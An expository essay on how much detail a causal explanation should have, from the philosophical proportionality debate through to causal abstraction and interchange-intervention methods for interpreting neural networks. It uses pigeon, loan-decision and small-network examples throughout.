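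Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper "Mental Causation" introduced Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and no others. If she pecks at a scarlet target, is it because the target is red or because it is scarlet? According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo claims at least that "red" is the better answer, and more strongly that "red" is true here and "scarlet" is false. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red. A description of a cause is proportional if it has neither more nor less detail than the effect depends on.

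Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, examines explanations with too little detail. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food. We could then say it pecked because it encountered something stimulating (a red target, a tickle or food). This is true, but it gives very little information about what happened. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, asks why people prefer "red" to both other answers, and what makes an explanation "just right".

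### Just enough for the effect

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, states an exact condition. The effect should have required the cause, so that nothing less would have done, and the cause should have been enough for the effect, so that it needed nothing more. He uses two technical terms to spell this out. One event is part of another, in the sense he needs, if the second is a more demanding version of the first. Driving home is part of speeding home in this sense, and a target's being red is part of its being scarlet. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause must then meet two requirements:

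1. No part of it screens it off.
2. It screens off anything that it is part of.

If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet fails the first requirement. Being coloured does not screen off red, because she would not have pecked at a blue target.

Yablo wanted to defend the ordinary belief that pains and desires cause behaviour, even though brain states underlie them. If a person would still have winced with a slightly different brain state underlying the pain, then the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is. Likewise, if a lender's network would have refused an applicant even if different nodes had registered her low income, her low income is a better candidate for the cause than the activity of the particular nodes that registered it.

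Sometimes the proportional description has to mention something outside the system. In an example Yablo borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as wanting to get onto that roof, and no manageable anatomical description would cover all of them and nothing else. They share a relation to the roof. This may be why we can describe a network briefly in terms of an applicant's references but not in terms of nodes.

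The condition compares a cause only with its own parts and with the things it is part of. Yablo warns against a stricter version, superproportionality, which requires a cause to screen off every other candidate and no other candidate to screen it off. Almost nothing would meet this requirement. He estimates that if screening off is as likely as not in each comparison, there is a 56% chance that two candidates will both fail and a 98% chance that five will all fail. In an algorithm, the last steps would screen off everything before them. If the final node would have produced a refusal whatever the applicant earned, her income would no longer count as a cause.

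The condition rules out "scarlet", but it may not rule out "something stimulating". A red target is one kind of stimulating thing, so the presence of something stimulating might count as part of the presence of a red target. If it does, it screens off red, because Sophie would also have pecked at food with no red target present. The vague answer would then be the right one. Yablo's main examples of parts are general properties, such as red in relation to scarlet, and the separate items in a combination, such as red in "red and round". These examples do not settle whether a list of alternatives also counts as a part.

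### Proportionality as accurate information

James Woodward, whose definition of explanation requires information about what would have changed the outcome, has a different version of proportionality. His 2010 version, which Blanchard quotes, has two conditions. An explanation must convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different. It must also convey only such information, so it must not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

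An explanation that uses the word "scarlet" can fail these conditions in more than one way. If it contrasts scarlet with every other color, it falsely implies that Sophie would not have pecked at a crimson target. A list of what she does at each shade would be true, but it would violate the second condition because it distinguishes dozens of shades of red that all have the same effect.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000 and approves everyone else. Incomes run from £0 to £59,000 in whole thousands, and the applicant earns £22,000. We can read each explanation as a rule for whom the lender refuses, then count how many of the 60 possible incomes it classifies correctly.

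| Explanation of the refusal | Incomes it gets right | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income is exactly 22" | 31 | Predicts approval for the other 29 incomes below 30 |
| "Your income is below 30" | 60 | None |
| "Your income is below 50" | 40 | Predicts refusal for the 20 incomes from 30 to 49 |
| "You applied" | 30 | Predicts refusal for all 30 incomes from 30 upwards |

The count falls when an explanation has too much detail, like the first, and when it has too little, like the last two. The kind of mistake also matters. If the applicant believes the first explanation, she may get a raise to 23, reapply and be refused again. If she believes the third, she will wait until she earns 50, although she could have had the loan at 30.

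A table with all 60 incomes and the lender's answer to each gets 60 right, as "below 30" does, so the count cannot decide between them. The table is worse only under Woodward's second condition, which the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued is too strong. In their example, as Blanchard reports it, a quantity Y is 6 whenever another quantity X is 3 or 22. If X is in fact 3, "Y is 6 because X is 3" seems a perfectly good explanation. Under the second condition, it is worse than "because X is either 3 or 22", which seems wrong.

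Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality to avoid such problems. In the new version, an explanation is better, other things being equal, if it more fully represents how the effect depends on the cause. "Exactly 22" is still a worse explanation than "below 30", but the table no longer is, because it represents the lender's behaviour completely. Blanchard is not convinced that Shapiro and Sober's example requires giving up so much. He points out that even under the new version, an explanation that mentions scarlet is at best as good as one that mentions red, so people may still use the simpler one.

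This is a bigger concession for algorithms than for pigeons. Nobody could write down what a pigeon would do in every possible situation, so a complete table is not a practical alternative to a simple explanation. But anyone can produce the table in a second for a small program that reads only an income. If the table is as good an explanation as the rule, proportionality does not help when someone has a full record and understands nothing.

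### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality does not restrict which variables people use. In Woodward's theory, a variable can be anything with at least two possible values. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour, and it would have crashed at any speed above 30. One explanation uses a variable with the values "above 30" and "not above 30". Another uses a variable whose only values are 50 and 20. The car crashes at 50 but not at 20, so this variable also matches the effect exactly and makes no irrelevant distinctions. The two conditions from 2010 therefore give no reason to prefer the more general explanation. Similarly, in the loan example, one could say that the lender refused the applicant because she earned 22 rather than 45, which is correct for those two incomes but does not cover the other 58.

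Franklin-Hall argues that the obvious repair, requiring an explanation to cover all the possibilities (which philosophers call exhaustivity), makes explanations too general. The best explanation of the pigeon's pecking would then be "something stimulating", because that variable covers every way of making it peck. Similarly, if a lender refuses people for a low income, arrears, a missing signature or suspected fraud, the exhaustive explanation of any refusal would be that at least one ground for refusal applied, which is correct but doesn't help any of the applicants. Franklin-Hall also considers balancing exhaustivity against stability, which is roughly how far a relation continues to hold when circumstances change, and finds that this does not pick out the explanations scientists actually give either. She thinks every causal theory of explanation faces this problem in some form.

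Blanchard replies that Franklin-Hall misunderstands exhaustivity. In his view, a good explanation should fully describe how the outcome depends on the factors it mentions, but it need not mention every factor that could have produced the same outcome. He also argues that the vague explanation does badly at identifying changes that would have made the outcome different, which is what an explanation is for. A person told only "something stimulating" would not know whether to remove the red target, the food or the feather.

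His test combines abstraction and specificity. One explanation is more abstract than another if the second implies the first but not the other way round. "Red" is more abstract than "scarlet" because every scarlet target is red, but not every red target is scarlet. For specificity, suppose the variable in explanation B is a function of the variable in explanation A together with some others. A is more specific than B if changing those other variables affects neither A's variable nor the outcome. The best explanation is the most abstract one that has no rival that is both less abstract and more specific.

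This test works for the pigeon. "Something stimulating" is a function of red, tickling and food. While the target is red, adding or removing food changes neither the target's colour nor whether the pigeon pecks, so red is more specific and therefore better. One can also treat red as a function of its shades, such as scarlet and crimson. But a scarlet target cannot become crimson and stay scarlet, so scarlet is not more specific than red in the defined sense. Red is therefore better than scarlet, because it is more abstract and no less specific.

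Blanchard restricts his test to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of everything that makes them peck is a good answer. A lender could likewise explain its policy by publishing all its grounds for refusal, but the list would not tell one applicant why the lender refused her.

The test is less helpful when an event has two causes that are each sufficient, such as the earlier applicant's low income and arrears. While her income stays low, adding or removing the arrears does not change the decision, so "low income" is more specific than "low income or arrears". But a higher income alone would not have got her the loan. Blanchard mostly sets such cases aside because the simple account of causation he uses does not cover them.

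### Red or yellow

In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) found a different difficulty with the test. Suppose a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow targets. Lemeire and Buijsman invent the word "redow" for anything red or yellow. When the pigeon pecks at a red target, one could say that it pecked because the target was redow. Most people would rather say that it pecked because the target was red, and add, if asked, that it also pecks at yellow.

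Blanchard's test correctly favours "red" over "scarlet" as an explanation, but it also favours "redow" over "red". "Redow" is more abstract, because everything red is redow, and "red" is not more specific, because making the target yellow stops it being red.

Food and yellow are both alternatives to red that make the pigeon peck. The test treats them differently only because food can be present along with a red target, while one target cannot be red and yellow all over. That difference has little to do with why "redow" seems artificial. The problem also affects the loan example, since nobody has two incomes at once. Suppose a programming error makes the lender also refuse applicants with an income of exactly 47. "Below 30 or exactly 47" is more abstract than "below 30", and by the same reasoning "below 30" is not more specific. The test therefore favours the odd combination, even for an applicant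 who earns 22.

Forbidding all combinations would not help. If a pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow, the best explanation seems to be that the target was brightly coloured, even though "brightly coloured" could also be written as a list of colours. Lemeire and Buijsman think the difference is that brightness has a single measure. In a common system for describing colours on computers, one of the three numbers that define a colour gives its brightness. Checking whether something is redow (red or yellow) means checking for red and then for yellow.

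### The shortest description

Lemeire and Buijsman make this idea precise by measuring how long a description has to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. A string of 1,000 random digits has a complexity of about 1,000, because the program has to contain the digits themselves. A string that repeats "0001" 250 times has a much lower complexity, because a short program can print it using a loop. The complexity of a set, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that determines whether any given thing belongs to the set.

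An explanation of an output, in their account, picks out a set of inputs that includes the one in question and that all get the same output. They then define what makes a set a natural unit. A set S is decomposable if one can divide it into two different, non-empty sets, S1 and S2, that together make up S, so that

K(S) = K(S1) + K(S2 | S1).

The last term is the length of the shortest program for S2, given the shortest program for S1. The equation only has to hold up to a constant. When it does, describing the two pieces takes no more information than describing the whole. A variable is uniform if its set is not decomposable.

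"Redow" is decomposable, because the only way to describe it is to describe red and then yellow. The set of all squares is not, because dividing it into large and small squares would require saying where "large" begins, which the description of the whole set did not need. Scarlet, red and colour are all uniform, so uniformity alone does not select a level. The best explanation uses a uniform set that contains the actual input and no input with a different output, and that is not part of any larger set of this kind. For a pigeon that pecks at everything red, this set is the red targets. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, the set would be the scarlet targets.

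The loan example illustrates this roughly, without actually calculating K. Any number from 0 to 59 fits in six binary digits. "Below 30" needs one such number and an instruction to compare, while a table of the lender's answers needs 60 digits, one for each income. Dividing the refused incomes at 15 would require a second number, so "below 30" is uniform. "Exactly 22" is also short, but its set is not the largest. "Below 50" and "you applied" are not candidates because they include people whom the lender approves, even though "you applied" is the shortest of all. If the lender also refuses an income of 47, "below 30 or exactly 47" needs two numbers, the same two needed to describe its parts separately. It therefore splits into two explanations, and "below 30" is the one for an applicant who earns 22.

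Explanations often need several variables. Lemeire and Buijsman call a set composable if it is the overlap of two sets, neither of which contains the other, and describing those two sets takes no more information than describing the overlap. The set of big red rectangles is composable from the big things, the red things and the rectangles. Requiring that neither set contain the other also prevents unnecessary generality. For example, "rectangle" is not composable from "rectangle" and "four-sided figure", because every rectangle already has four sides. The best variables for an explanation are uniform ones that compose its set in this way.

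The same work points out a weakness in decision trees, which people often use to explain opaque programs. A decision tree is a series of questions that leads to an answer. It works well for simple thresholds, such as an income below 30, but needs many branches to describe all the black squares of a chessboard, which a short program can describe by their regular pattern. For the same reason, a tree is a poor way to describe how a network recognises a rectangle in a picture.

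The method still has trouble with the applicant who had both a low income and arrears. Each ground is uniform and sufficient for refusal, and their combination is decomposable in the same way as "redow". The applicant therefore belongs to two of these largest sets, and the test gives two equally good explanations. Neither shows that she would have to change both facts. This follows from treating an explanation as a sufficient condition, which need not describe what happens when it does not hold.

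### Whether anyone can measure the shortest description

A well-known practical drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every string. Lemeire and Buijsman reply that they do not need the minimum length, because they only want to compare proposed explanations, and in simple cases the shortest program is beyond dispute. They admit that the shortest program is harder to find for a neural network with millions of parameters.

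The reply works better for comparing two rules than for showing that a variable is uniform. Writing a short program for a set puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But to show that a set cannot be divided without lengthening the description, one would have to know that no shorter program exists for any of its possible pieces. Failing to find a short description is weak evidence that there is none. For example, GPT-6 Astra's failure to work out the rules of three unfamiliar games from the weights of trained networks did not show that the networks had no simple description.

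The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so the choice of language changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant. That constant matters little for very long descriptions, but the examples here are very short, and it could easily be larger than the differences in their complexity. If a language had words for "redow" and yellow but none for red, "redow" would be the simple term, and its speakers would have to describe red as "redow but not yellow".

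Lemeire and Buijsman say that other measures of description length would also work. One alternative, minimum description length, also requires a choice at the start, because it is mainly used to find the best model within a given class of models. For explanations meant for human readers, the obvious choice is a language in which the short terms are the ones people already know. This would fit Lemeire and Buijsman's motivation, since they compare their test to the rules of good conversation, under which speakers should be informative, relevant and brief. However, the right amount of detail would then depend partly on the audience.

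Whether a variable is uniform also depends on what one can observe. Lemeire and Buijsman imagine scientists who measure a pigeon's brain and find that red targets, food and tickling all set off a similar process, which makes the bird peck. "Something stimulating" is then a uniform variable, because the scientists can define it by that process instead of by a list. Similarly, if a single node in a network became active whenever an applicant had a low income or arrears, an engineer who could see the node would have reason to treat the combination as a natural unit, but it would still be an arbitrary list to an applicant who couldn't see the node.

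### Depth and robustness

Buijsman earlier proposed a broader standard, which he calls explanatory depth. An explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It can do this by using more abstract variables, being broader or being more accurate. For abstract variables, he adopts Blanchard's test. For example, the classifier that mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana would probably have made the same mistake if the yellow had been elsewhere in the picture, so it is better to say that it erred because the picture was mostly yellow than because a particular set of pixels was yellow.

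Breadth is the range of cases that a generalization covers. If a gene makes people take all kinds of risks, and someone with the gene goes bungee-jumping, citing the general effect explains the jump better than saying that the gene makes people go bungee-jumping. Accuracy can require more detail. If only one type of cholesterol causes heart disease, naming that type explains a patient's disease better than citing cholesterol in general, even if the patient has the harmful type.

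Buijsman extends breadth to cover more than one algorithm. A network that relied on fingers to recognise a tench had learned an irrelevant feature because it was common in the training pictures of that fish. The same generalization can explain why a hiring program for engineering jobs rejects women. Buijsman thinks this makes it a better explanation than one that applies to a single network, even though it leaves out how the correlation affects the output. To measure a generalization's accuracy across algorithms, he suggests taking the squared difference between what it predicts and what each algorithm does, and averaging this over all the inputs and algorithms considered.

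Depth is a reason to reject a complete table of inputs and outputs. Although the table is perfectly accurate, its variables are not abstract and it applies to only one program. Buijsman says that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and slightly more accurate one, but he leaves open how much accuracy to give up for more abstract variables or wider application. A reviewer pointed out to him that an explanation should not get credit for covering irrelevant algorithms, and he leaves it to later work to define which are relevant.

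Even the measure of accuracy depends on which inputs one counts and how often. The table above counted every income once, and "below 50" did better than "exactly 22", by 40 to 31. Suppose instead that the lender has 100 applicants, of whom 20 earn less than 30, including one who earns 22, while 70 earn from 30 to 49 and 10 earn 50 or more. "Exactly 22" is then right for 81 of them, because it correctly predicts all 80 approvals and one denial, while "below 50" is right for only 30. "Below 30" is perfect in both cases, but when no available explanation is perfect, the choice of cases can determine which one is most accurate.

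Vaassen makes this choice explicit by looking for robust dependencies, which hold across the situations where the algorithm is used. He imagines a hiring program in which having no digits in one's Twitter name raises the chance of success by 0.02 per cent, but only for a white woman with a law degree from a foreign university. The lack of digits might be a cause of someone's success, but the dependency is too fragile to be of much interest. In another of his examples, the only applicants who can get a government job without a university degree are those with an IQ above 150 who are firmly unwilling to believe conspiracy theories. A degree is therefore necessary for nearly every applicant, which is worth knowing.

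Robustness is less exact than the other tests, since Vaassen does not say how many situations a dependency has to cover. It can also leave out dependencies that matter to some people. The person with the foreign law degree might be very interested in the fragile dependency if it decided her application, and so might an investigator looking for discrimination. Vaassen looks for dependencies people can rely on because he is concerned with those who want to plan their lives.

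### Whether there is one right level

If Yablo's stronger claim about the pigeon is correct, red caused the pecking and scarlet did not, so an explanation that mentions scarlet is false. That would be a reason to think that one level of detail is right, whatever anybody's interests are. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that a theory of causation should not require causes to be proportional. Woodward treats proportionality as a way in which true causal claims can differ in quality. On his view, the applicant's income of exactly 22 can be a cause of the refusal, and the problem with mentioning it is what it suggests about other incomes. His view seems more plausible, because the lender did read the number 22 and would not have refused if the number had been 45.

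The right level of detail also depends on the outcome to be explained. Suppose another lender offers everyone four times their income, and the applicant asks why it offered her 88 rather than any other amount. "Because you earn less than 30" now has too little detail, and "because you earn exactly 22" has just enough. Once she has chosen the question, though, the answer depends on the lender's program and no longer on what she would like to know. Under this program, every change in income changes the offer. Similarly, the first lender's program makes "below 50" wrong about someone who earns 35.

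The tests can therefore rule out many explanations without referring to anyone's interests, but several usually remain. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) measures explanatory power by the range of questions an explanation can answer about what would have happened if conditions had been different, and acknowledges that other dimensions of explanatory power may lead to different results. Even counting these questions requires deciding which ones to include. Buijsman says he deliberately left the person asking out of his account, but he expects experiments to show that the account needs to include them.

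The tests give different results for the lender that mistakenly refuses an income of 47. The explanation "below 30" is right for 59 of the 60 incomes, and adding "or exactly 47" makes it right for all of them. The addition is therefore an improvement by Woodward's later standard and by Blanchard's test. By Lemeire and Buijsman's test, it does not belong in an explanation of why the lender refused someone who earns 22. By Buijsman's standard, there are reasons for and against the addition, since the longer rule is more accurate but other lenders are unlikely to have the same fault. Most applicants don't need to know about the exception, but an applicant whose employer has just offered her a new job at £47,000 does need to know about it before she applies again.

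## When a simpler account is true of the system

Comparing a lender's decisions with applicants' incomes can show whether it refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000. An explanation of what happens inside the program is harder to check, because programs that work in different ways can make identical decisions. Neural networks make this harder still because their nodes have no labels. A bank may claim that its network first works out whether an applicant's income is low, then whether she has arrears, and refuses her if either is true. This may correctly summarise what the nodes do, or it may only fit the decisions.

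Causal abstraction is a theory of what makes a simpler summary true of a neural network. It treats both as causal models, the network with very many variables and the summary with a few. The summary is true of the network if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the summary. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the search for intelligible algorithms inside networks.

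To test the bank's claim, an engineer could find the part of the network that supposedly registers low income and give it the state it would have for a well-paid applicant, leaving the other parts alone. If the claim is true and the applicant has no arrears, the refusal should change to an approval. Swapping in a state from another input is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

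### Matching interventions

Call the detailed model L, for low-level, and the simple one H, for high-level. Two translations connect them. One, written τ (tau), turns a state of L into a state of H. The other, written ω (omega), turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Run(L_i) stands for the values of all the variables in L after an intervention i. The translations form an exact transformation if

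τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, one can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the simple model, and the result is the same. Some states of the network may have no translation, but every state of the simple model must correspond to at least one state of the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that two models related in this way agree about what would happen as well as about what does happen.

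An account that fits everything a network does on ordinary inputs can still be badly wrong about interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines small networks that process three handwritten digits in red or green ink, and considers 64 possible accounts of how they work. However many ordinary runs an observer records, an account chosen from those runs alone will mispredict at least 36% of a set of simple interventions for some network that fits the same observations. An auditor who can intervene can eliminate accounts until the remaining ones predict the whole set correctly, but only if a correct account was among the 64.

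Constructive abstraction is a stricter kind of exact transformation. It assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of network variables, and no two groups overlap. A rule for each group turns the values in that group into a value of the simple variable. Network variables outside every group are left out. The simple model therefore ignores some distinctions, but it must correctly predict the effects of changing any variable it keeps.

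### A network of thirteen variables

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It does the same task as their circuit, which compares two shapes and two facial expressions. In the circuit, B1 is 1 if the shapes match, B2 is 1 if the expressions match, and C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

The network has four inputs, X1 to X4, then two layers of four nodes each, and an output Y. Each node after the inputs adds up weighted values from the layer before and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative. The nodes of the first layer, here called F1 to F4, compare the members of each pair:

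- F1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and F2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- F3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and F4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

If every input is 0 or 1, F1 + F2 is 0 when the shapes match and 1 when they differ. F3 + F4 does the same for the expressions. The second layer, G1 to G4, compares these two sums and also passes them on:

- G1 = max(0, (F1 + F2) − (F3 + F4)) and G2 = max(0, (F3 + F4) − (F1 + F2))
- G3 = F1 + F2 and G4 = F3 + F4

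The output is Y = max(0, G1 + G2 − 0.99 × G3 − 0.99 × G4). The network's answer is "alike" if Y is 0 and "not alike" if Y is above 0. The last two weights have to be negative because, if they were +0.99 instead, the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs differ, would give Y = 1.98 and the wrong answer.

To show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, we match each A with the corresponding X, and C with Y. B1 corresponds to F1 and F2 together, and is 1 if those two nodes are equal. B2 corresponds to F3 and F4 in the same way. The four nodes of the second layer correspond to nothing in the circuit.

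For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the shapes match and the expressions differ. The first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1), so Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "not alike". The circuit gives the same answer, since B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.

For the intervention, we use a second input, (0, 1, 0, 0), where the shapes differ and the expressions match. The network's output is again "not alike". Its first layer is (0, 1, 0, 0), so F3 and F4 are both 0. We then rerun the original input with F3 and F4 set to these values. The first layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), everything after it is 0, and the output changes to "alike". In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets B2 to 1 while B1 stays at 1, which makes C equal to 1. The circuit therefore predicts the change, although neither input by itself produces "alike".

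With inputs of 0 and 1, any such swap leaves each of the two sums at 0 or 1, so four cases cover all of them:

| F1 + F2 | F3 + F4 | Second layer | Y | Network's answer | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Alike | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | Not alike | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Alike | 1 |

The account "the network checks each pair and then compares the results" is therefore true of this network, even though it doesn't mention the second layer or any weights.

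Most accounts of larger networks match only partly, and researchers cannot try every swap. They usually score an account by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of sampled swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. Suppose an investigator wrongly thinks that, in the example, F3 alone registers whether the expressions match. With 16 possible inputs and 16 to swap from, there are 256 swaps of F3. The circuit predicts the network's answer after 176 of them, or 69%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the score suggests, correctly, that F3 is involved in the comparison but is not the only part involved.

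### Rotating the network's variables

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of this network by hand. Training usually spreads a piece of information over many nodes, and each of those nodes carries other information too. When researchers trained networks on the same task, they could not find the circuit by assigning groups of nodes to B1 and B2, but they found it after rotating the space of a layer's node values.

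A rotation can separate facts that a layer's nodes combine. Let p be 1 if the shapes differ and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if the expressions differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer stores these facts in two nodes with the values u = p + q and v = q − p. Each node combines the two comparisons, but q is half of u + v, and p is half of u − v. Going from u and v to p and q rotates the axes by 45 degrees and changes the scale.

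To swap only q, one rotates, replaces q and rotates back. For example, the original input might have p = 0 and q = 1, which makes u and v both 1, while the other input has p = 1 and q = 0, which makes u 1 and v −1. Replacing the original q with the other input's q makes p and q both 0, so u and v are both 0. Copying either node from one run to the other could not produce this state.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds the rotation automatically. It starts with some rotation, performs many swaps, and keeps adjusting the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to those the simple model predicts. The method found a perfect match for variables that record whether two things are equal, and another in a task of judging whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails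 "animal". However, the pattern that seemed to record entailment turned out to consist of separate records of the two words, while the pattern for equality did not break down in this way. A perfect match can therefore leave it unclear what exactly that part of the network represents.

Geiger and colleagues call the general procedure abstraction under translation. One first uses a reversible translation to describe the network with new variables, and then looks for a constructive abstraction. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if this succeeds. The definition always depends on the translations one allows, which might be rotations only, all linear functions or any reversible function.

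### When the mapping does the work

Philosophers saw the danger of too loose a standard long before anyone applied these ideas to neural networks. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its states, in order, to the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If we label the first as the first state of some program, the second as the second, and so on, the rock has apparently run the program.

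The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation. Labelling the rock's states afterwards does not meet this requirement, because we can't tell from the labels what the rock would have done if one part had been different. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement more precise.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that matching interventions are not enough if any reversible mapping is allowed. In that case, every algorithm for a task is true of every network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

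1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended.
2. Each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.
4. The network has enough nodes, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate any variable of any algorithm from that layer. After a swap, the mapping can select a state of the layer that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The mapping carries out the steps of the algorithm, so the network only has to store the input and respond to the state it receives.

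The proof shows that such a mapping exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks to compare two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers. In each of three layers, they then looked for the circuit with both comparisons. With rotations, the interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear mapping, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex mapping also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

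They did the same with Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the market, and Ben gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the non-linear mapping gave perfect scores for models with random weights at every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping scored nearly 100% from the start of training. The model could not yet do the task at that point, so a high score under such a mapping is not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

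One of the algorithms for comparing pairs was a partial exception. It copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, and its score stayed near 50% under every mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mappings were too small to find it. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard the required interventions were to learn, but this applies only to that algorithm, since the misleading mappings for the others were easy to find.

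### Many perfect explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping to a network's own nodes, with no rotation or other translation, avoids the problem and leads to a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three nodes each, and one output.

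Several algorithms can compute even this simple function. A network could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output yes if the first condition is true and the second is false. Or it could compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output yes if either condition is true. These algorithms give the same outputs but have different intermediate variables, so they are different claims about what happens inside the network.

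Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly with the rest removed. They found 85, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 readings of its nodes as logical operations, all consistent with the nodes' activity. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of nodes that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

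Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

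These totals are larger than the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and only place it in different nodes. A circuit that works by itself is also only sufficient for the output, like the few pixels that are enough for an image label when the others are masked, and may not be the part that produced the output in the whole network. But this objection does not apply to the second search, where interventions on the intact network still showed perfect matches for two algorithms. It is also unclear how far the results apply to large language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

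The interchange test requires a candidate algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to derive the simple model from measurements of the network instead. In a small network that judges whether numbers are divisible, one variable found this way had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected. Other expected concepts matched less well. The method may have failed there, or the network may solve the problem differently.

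### Limiting the mappings

The most common response to the triviality result is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. Besides being convenient, this restriction has some justification, because later parts of the network can easily use information in linear form. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks, from arithmetic to factual recall, in which researchers have found linear variables in language models. They knew of no non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model, though small networks that repeat sequences of symbols do use them. If large models also use them, a rule that allows only linear mappings will miss some true accounts.

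A limit on mappings can also fail to exclude false accounts. Geiger and colleagues describe a second comparison circuit with two inner variables. D1 is 1 if the shapes match, but nothing uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. If we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, the new variables behave exactly like those of the original circuit. However, setting B1 to 0 now means fixing D1 at 0 and replacing D2's rule with one that reports whether the expressions differ. Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the original one in a minimal sense, but admit that many people will feel strongly that it does not.

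Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that something similar happens with linear mappings. They begin with a thought experiment about English grammar, in which a verb's form depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, not on the subject's gender. They imagine adding to a competent language model a node that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A linear mapping can nevertheless define a variable that combines this idle node with the pattern of activity that controls the verb. Swapping the variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as though the model had a rule that women take plural verbs. The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature.

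They found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear function of just two dimensions. One was the false rule about women and plural verbs. Another, a carry variable in addition, looked much more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers correctly about 99% of the time, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. Earlier researchers had not found such a variable with rotations alone, but with the slightly more flexible mapping, they found one that responded well to swaps. In a successful swap, putting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81.

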